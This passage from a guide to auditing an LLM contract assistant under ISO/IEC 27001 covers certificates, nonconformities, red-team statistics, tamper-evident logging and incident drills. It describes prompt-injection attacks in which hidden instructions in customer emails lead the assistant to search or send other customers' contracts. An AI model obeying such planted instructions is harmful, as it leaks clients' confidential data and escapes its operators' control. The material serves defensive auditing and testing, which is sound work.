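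| Evidence | Where to find the account's permissions and the approval records |
| Review status | Reviewed on 2 November 2026; due again in May or when the model, tools or contract changes |

Here the administrator owns the control and keeps it working, while the head of contracts owns the risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the administrator leaves and nobody takes over, the control may lapse even though the risk still has an owner.

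The last entry is easy to neglect. OWASP recommends a review whenever the AI system, its use, the applicable rules or the risk changes, so a supplier's new model version could require a review of the record months before the annual audit.

### Typical findings, and which are nonconformities

One likely finding is that the firm left the AI service out of scope. If the certified scope covers customer contracts and the assistant reads them, leaving the assistant out of the risk assessment is a nonconformity against clause 6.1.2. The firm may also have failed to consider its dependence on the supplier under clause 4.3. But if only the sales division uses the assistant, and the certificate covers only the data centre, there may be no nonconformity. The assistant is then uncertified, and the firm must not imply to customers that it is certified.

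An auditor may also find a risk register with ten rows copied from OWASP, each rated "medium" and owned by the head of security. If consequences, likelihoods or owners are missing, that is a clear nonconformity, because clause 6.1.2 requires all three. If every cell is filled in, the auditor needs evidence that nobody assessed the risks to raise a nonconformity. An entry about poisoned fine-tuning data would be suspicious in a firm that does no fine-tuning, and an interview with the named owner may show whether anyone assessed the risks.

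The auditor may also find a control marked as in place that doesn't cover the assistant. Suppose the auditor writes:

> The Statement of Applicability lists A.5.18 as in place, and the access policy requires a quarterly review of every account. The June and September reviews omit the assistant's account.

This is a nonconformity because the firm did not do what its own policy requires. IAS explains that an auditor must record a nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence, and must not suggest its cause or solution. The firm has to find the cause itself. Reviewing the missing account corrects this case. But if the reviewers take their list of accounts from the personnel system, which has no entries for agents, the firm must also change the list or the next agent will be missing.

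Finally, the firm may have filed the model supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without reading its scope. A certificate for the supplier's consulting business is not evidence about the service that processes the firm's emails. Filing the certificate unread is a nonconformity if the firm's supplier procedure requires a review that nobody did, or if the risk assessment depends on controls that the certificate doesn't cover. If the firm has other good evidence about the service, the unread certificate may deserve only a comment. The Cloud Security Alliance advises AI customers to evaluate the companies their provider relies on, such as the one that hosts the model, and to document which party is responsible for which controls.

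Auditors grade nonconformities as minor or major. *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the ISO/IEC 17021-1 definition. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Several minor ones about the same requirement or issue can also add up to a major one if they demonstrate a systemic failure. One forgotten account would probably be minor. If the access reviews, the inventory, the change process and the internal audits had all missed every AI system, the auditor could reasonably call that a systemic failure.

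Before a firm can get its first certificate, it has to close any major nonconformity and have a plan for correcting minor ones. If the certification body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

A successful prompt injection is not automatically a nonconformity. A note in ISO/IEC 27006-1 says that controls may not always have their intended effect, and the firm's register already includes the risk that an employee approves a misleading reply. The case would be different if the assistant had sent the contracts from its own account, because the firm recorded AI-1 as in place, and under AI-1 that account can't send them.

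### What a certificate tells a customer

For example, the certification body BSI certifies in its *Certificate of Registration* (2026) that the management system of Applicable Limited, a British company, complies with ISO/IEC 27001:2022. The certified scope is the design and provision of secured communication and Microsoft 365 solutions, with related support and services. The certificate also gives the version and date of the Statement of Applicability. A customer can learn from it which activities BSI certified, but not whether they involve an LLM or which controls apply to that LLM.

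Certificates for other firms have the same limit. A certificate whose scope covers the contract assistant is evidence that an independent body checked a sample of the management system and found that it met the standard. The certificate makes it more likely that somebody owns the assistant's risks and that the firm will correct problems it finds. But it is not evidence that the assistant resists prompt injection or gives correct answers, so "Our AI is ISO 27001 certified" is a misleading claim.

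A customer should first check who issued the certificate because, as ISO27001security points out, anyone can issue one without following the certification rules. An accredited certification body answers to an accreditation body that checks its work. According to ANSI, certification bodies accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, had until 31 March 2026 to move to the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1.

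The customer should then compare the scope with the service it is buying. IBM's *What is ISO 27001?* notes that certification covers only the scope the company chose, which may be a single business unit or location. IBM lists its certified services and provides its confidential Statements of Applicability on request. According to High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*, the statement is the document people request most often after the certificate.

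The customer should ask for the current version of the statement. Applicable's certificate took effect on 13 June 2026 and refers to a statement dated 25 February 2025. That is fine if the controls have not changed, but a statement written before a firm installed an LLM application may not include the controls for it. ISO27001security argues that putting the version on the certificate discourages firms from updating their controls. But HKAS notes that a change to the statement requires a new certificate only if it changes the coverage of the controls, so the problem is smaller than it sounds. Adding AI-1 could count as such a change, but waiting until the next audit to add it would leave the firm without a control it needs now.

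A customer with a lot at stake can ask the firm for more than the certificate, such as the risk entry on incoming email and the controls that treat that risk. It can also negotiate a right to audit the assistant, with the OWASP list as one of the criteria. Its own auditor could then examine the assistant without relying on the certification body's sample.

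## What evidence would show that the controls work?

Evidence that a control limits damage is usually stronger than evidence that a model resists attack, and it takes less work to collect. An auditor can check in minutes whether the contract assistant's account has permission to send contracts. Measuring how often the model follows hidden instructions takes hundreds of tests, and the results may no longer hold once the supplier releases a new version.

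### Designed, in place and working

A control can be well designed on paper but never put in place, or be in place and still not work. The table therefore separates the evidence for design, implementation and effectiveness for AI-1, the firm's rule that an employee must review and send every reply that contains contract terms or an attachment.

| Question | Evidence for AI-1 | What remains unknown |
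|---|---|---|
| Would it reduce the risk if the firm carried it out? | The approved rule, and a diagram of how drafts reach the mail system | Whether anyone built it |
| Is it in place? | An export of the account's permissions, and a test email that the mail system refuses to send | Whether the setting was the same in June |
| Does it work? | A year of sent mail matched with approvals, and a record of whether reviewers caught planted errors | Whether they would catch a subtler error |

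HITRUST assessors check separately whether an organisation has a policy and a procedure, has implemented the requirement, measures it and manages the problems it finds. Watkins says the table in Annex E of ISO/IEC 27006-1 gives ISO/IEC 27001 auditors a list of possible evidence for each control's design and implementation. An auditor who collected only that evidence would know that AI-1 exists, but not whether reviewers read the drafts.

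The difference between a control being in place and a control working matters most for defences that work only some of the time. AIS-15, the AI Controls Matrix's control for prompt injection, calls for mechanisms that help a model tell instructions from data. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an auditor examines how developers mark the boundary, for example with special delimiters around outside text. Even if every delimiter is in place, the auditor needs test results to know how often the model still follows instructions in the outside text.

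### What an auditor could sample

A sample is unreliable if the list it comes from is incomplete. For several controls, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain the complete list of items and check it against other records before sampling from it. For the contract assistant, the auditor could compare the firm's list of approved tools with the tool names in the logs. Any tool that appears only in the logs is an audit finding.

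The table lists evidence that would show the controls work against the main risks. A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Risk | Evidence to sample | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01:2026) | Red-team reports | Date, model version, number of attempts, and whether the attackers revised their text |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026) | Searches from a test account with a trainee's rights | No passage comes from the directors' folder |
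| Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) | An export of tool permissions, and the log of blocked actions | The permissions match the approved list, and forbidden requests appear as refused |
| Supply chain (LLM04:2026) | The supplier's change notices | Each model version in the logs has an approved change behind it |
| Data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) | Change records for the contract store | One person filed each trusted contract and another checked it |
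| Unbounded consumption (LLM06:2026) | Bills, and a test request that exceeds the budget | The application stops the request at the limit |
| Misinformation (LLM07:2026) | Sent replies, compared with the signed contracts | The error rate is within the limit that the firm set |
| Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) | Test results and tickets for fixes | Someone repeated the test after the fix |

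Tickets let the auditor follow a weakness from discovery to repair. The Cloud Security Alliance expects each finding to have an owner, dates, a status and evidence of completion, and expects someone to verify the fix after deployment. A red-team report with six findings and six retested fixes may be better evidence than a report with no findings, because it shows that the testers were able to find weaknesses.

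An empty log of blocked actions is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that nobody attacked the assistant or that the logging broke. The firm can find out by making a harmless but forbidden request every month and checking that the system refuses it and records the refusal.

### Why testing a model differs from testing ordinary software

When developers fix a bug in ordinary software, they rerun the test that exposed it. If the test passes, it will normally keep passing until someone changes the code. A passing test is weaker evidence for a language model because the model's output can vary even when nobody has changed anything.

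Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an example from the safety report for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic ran 328 harmful prompts five times each and found four that produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, only about half the responses were bad, so a tester who ran that prompt once would have had roughly an even chance of missing the problem.

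Agents add another source of variation. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists multi-step execution and persistent state among their distinguishing features. If the contract assistant saves a note during the first test, the note may change the result of the second. Testers should therefore clear its memory between tests, unless they are testing the memory.

The supplier may also replace the model, and attackers will change their text, so replaying old attacks isn't enough. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with human attackers as well as automated ones.

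### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The firm can then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of such attempts succeed. But an attacker may make many attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

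| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The true rate may be far below the upper bound, so the last column isn't a forecast. Kaur argues that clean tests are good evidence against common failures and poor evidence against rare ones. If the assistant obeyed one hidden instruction in 20, the chance that all 300 attacks would fail would be about one in five million, so a clean test rules out an assistant that is highly vulnerable to this kind of email.

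#### Where the assumptions fail

Test emails are rarely independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so if one version fails, its siblings probably will too. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 templates, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 emails provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to roughly 1.9%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence statistically where it matters.

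The correction is much larger when the tester adapts. If an expert sends 100 emails, revising each one based on the last, Kaur counts them as a single trial because the attempts form one campaign. To repeat the trial, a different tester has to start from scratch. After three unsuccessful campaigns, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 63% per campaign. The firm would need 29 unsuccessful campaigns to bring it below 10%.

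A determined attacker breaks the calculation's remaining assumptions. The calculation assumes that the test emails are typical of real ones, but the attacker chooses the text and has reason to look for wording that the testers missed, perhaps by rehearsing on a rented copy of the model. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on failures with another set unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

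#### Counting successes and failures correctly

Automated scoring can produce misleading test results. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that reported a large number of successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a scorer will flag about 306, of which nine are real. For the contract assistant, testers can avoid judging the reply's wording by checking whether the model requested the forbidden search or email.

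A crash or timeout can also be mistaken for resistance to an attack. If 40 of the 300 requests timed out, the assistant resisted at most 260 attacks. *PACE* (2026), a study of software that limits agents' tool calls, reports technical failures separately and excludes results from the main table when the failure rate exceeds 5%.

Finally, the auditor should ask whether the testers could have broken a weak system. The firm can find out by having them attack a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the system is strong. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so a failed campaign is very weak evidence that the system is strong.

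Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found only one measure of harm reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and trials. Auditors will often have to ask for these details.

### Evidence that damage stays contained

Suppose the firm's policy code blocks any request to attach one customer's contract to an email for another. A tester can replace the model with the small stand-in program described earlier and have it make that request. The policy code compares the two customer numbers and blocks the request. This result is repeatable, whichever model the firm rents and however the email is worded, because the code doesn't process the email's text.

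For rules enforced in code, the auditor can rely on a short list of tests, at least one for each rule, until someone changes the code or its settings. The change records under A.8.32 show when that happened. No comparable list exists for a model's resistance to attack, because even a supplier that publishes very low attack success rates has tested only some of the possible texts.

Containment evidence can also miss failures. The mail tool may block the attachment while a calendar tool sends it with a meeting invitation, so the auditor needs to test every tool that can pass data to an outsider. Policy code can contain bugs, and it covers only the harms that someone wrote a rule for. For example, a rule about attachments would not stop the assistant from promising a customer a two-year extension in an email without one.

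The firm should also keep testing how well the model resists attacks, because the results help it choose between suppliers and estimate how many bad drafts will reach the reviewers. But if the risk owner accepts the residual risk because the model resisted 300 attacks, the auditor should ask what happens when a later attack succeeds.

### What the logs must hold

A.8.15 requires the organisation to record relevant events and to store, protect and analyse the records. A.8.16 covers monitoring for anomalous behaviour and following it up. A firm can have excellent logs of logins and server errors and still be unable to explain why the assistant emailed a contract. An investigator needs one record, under one identifier, of all the inputs to the reply and all the resulting outputs.

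| Entry | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Input, as the model received it | An employee's screen won't show white text on a white background |
| Retrieved text, with each document's version | The instruction may have come from a stored contract instead of the email |
| Versions of the model and system prompt | The same input can give a different output after a change |
| Tool calls, with the details, the identity used and whether policy code allowed them | They show what the assistant tried to do as well as what it did |
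| Approvals, with the name, time and exact draft | Someone may have edited the draft after the employee approved it |
| Output | It shows what the customer received |

HITRUST similarly requires logs to include the exact input and output, the model version, the user account, the time and where the request came from. The firm should treat "exact input" as everything the application sends to the model, because a log of only what the employee typed would leave out the retrieved text.

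OWASP also suggests recording changes to an agent's saved memory, since a false note may cause harm months later. It suggests recording any reasoning the model writes out as well, but cautions that this text is also model output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An investigator should give more weight to the tool calls.

#### Making changes visible

The assistant's account must not be able to edit the log, and the developers who run the assistant shouldn't be able to either. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, where feasible. OWASP suggests signing a hash of the input, output and processing context together, and getting a timestamp from an independent authority. The timestamp prevents someone who holds the signing key from backdating a record.

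Signing each record won't reveal that someone deleted one. The firm can number the records, or include the previous record's hash in each one, so that a deletion leaves a visible break. The auditor can test this by removing a record from a copy of the log and running the firm's own check.

#### Patterns to look for

OWASP considers A.8.15 and A.8.16 fully applicable to AI systems but lacking in detail on AI attacks, so the firm has to write its own detection rules. OWASP's suggestions include looking for unusual sequences of actions, a high rate of refused requests, and a sensitive operation soon after the agent has retrieved outside content. For the contract assistant, a useful rule would raise an alert whenever an email from one customer leads to a search for another customer's contracts.

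### Logging and privacy

A log with all of these entries becomes a second copy of the firm's confidential mail and contracts. Guidance conflicts on whether the log should keep that data. HITRUST wants the exact prompt and response, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends removing or masking sensitive data in both before the application writes the log entry.

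If software removes customers' names and prices before storage, an investigator may be unable to work out whose prices leaked, but if the firm keeps everything, anyone who steals the log gets the contracts too. HITRUST also requires organisations to sanitise logs in line with their own policies, so the positions differ less than they first appear to. The firm still has to decide how much to keep and for how long.

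A reasonable compromise is to keep two records. The firm could hold the full text for 90 days, encrypted and open only to named investigators, and keep the times, versions, tool calls and approvals for longer. The second record can include a hash of each email, made with a secret key so that an outsider can't confirm guesses about its contents. If a dispute arises a year later, the firm can check whether the customer's copy of an email matches the one the assistant read. If an email led to a saved note, the firm should keep the email's full text for as long as the assistant can use the note.

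Auditors can check that the masking works by putting invented sensitive data through the system and looking for it in the logs, as the Cloud Security Alliance suggests. The Alliance also recommends recording who reads the logs, which matters here because an administrator could learn more from them than from the contract store.

### Incident drills

A single drill can produce evidence for all five Annex A controls on handling incidents. The firm sends the assistant an email from an outside account, with a hidden instruction to search for the contract of a second, invented customer, and times what follows.

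- Under A.5.24 (planning), the firm has already defined what counts as an AI incident and who may switch the assistant off.
- Under A.5.25 (assessing events), someone decides whether the alert is an incident. ISO defines an incident as one or more unwanted events with a significant probability of harming operations and threatening security, so a single blocked search may not qualify.
- Under A.5.26 (response), the team stops the assistant and removes the instruction from wherever it has spread, such as the contract store or a saved note.
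- Under A.5.27 (learning), the team adds the email to its test set and corrects whatever let it through.
- Under A.5.28 (collecting evidence), the team preserves the logs, the saved memory and the email before anyone cleans up.

Removing the instruction can conflict with collecting evidence, because an employee trying to help may delete the hostile document before anyone has copied it. The drill can reveal this problem with little effort.

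An agent may keep acting while people investigate, so OWASP says containment has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by revoking its credentials. Sending the assistant a message to stop is not enough, because it may be following someone else's instructions by then. The drill record should show how many minutes passed from the alert until the mail system first refused the assistant's login.

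OWASP also advises coordinating the technical response with any legal duty to report. For organisations OWASP describes as in scope, a serious incident can trigger several such duties at once, including those under the EU AI Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive.

### Retesting after the supplier changes the model

The 1% bound applies to the model version the testers attacked. If this week's logs show a different version from the one in the red-team report, the report is out of date, however recent it is. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to allow for extra assessments, in addition to the scheduled ones, when they deploy a new model. The same reasoning applies to a new tool, a rewritten system prompt or a newly indexed folder.

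The firm can divide its tests by what the change affects. A new model doesn't alter the policy code, so a quick rerun of the containment tests will confirm that everything is still connected. The firm has to repeat its tests of resistance and accuracy from scratch. It should run both sets of tests before it switches versions, as part of testing under A.8.29 and change management under A.8.32.

Small test sets will reveal only large changes. If a new version follows 5% of hidden instructions, 300 attempts should produce about 15 successes, which is easy to notice. But Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A supplier's claim to have halved the success rate is therefore hard for a customer to check.

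### Who can judge this evidence

An auditor needs to understand why 300 variations on one email are weak evidence, though not how to build a language model. Without that understanding, the auditor may accept a long red-team report and overlook the permissions export, which deserves more weight.

Formal requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI are recent and don't cover ISO/IEC 27001 certification. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, so an auditor who works only on ISO/IEC 27001 certificates doesn't have to meet it. The final draft from ISO (2025) has clauses on technical competence, auditors' experience, outside experts and audit time. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a "new certification market" that needs its own competence criteria. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*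 (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, the standard addresses challenges such as ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

The most detailed guidance on what to examine comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which released its guidelines for auditing application providers in June 2026. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* covers organisations that only use a supplier's service, and includes checks on configuration, staff training and incident logs. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the same package includes a 320-item questionnaire. A supplier's answers are a useful start, but an auditor still has to check them.

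This guidance covers what auditors should know and do but contains no data on what certification bodies examine when a client uses an LLM. The firm's internal audit is therefore the safer place for the tests above. When choosing an internal auditor, the firm could show each candidate the report on the 300 emails and ask what it proves. A good candidate will ask how the testers chose the emails.
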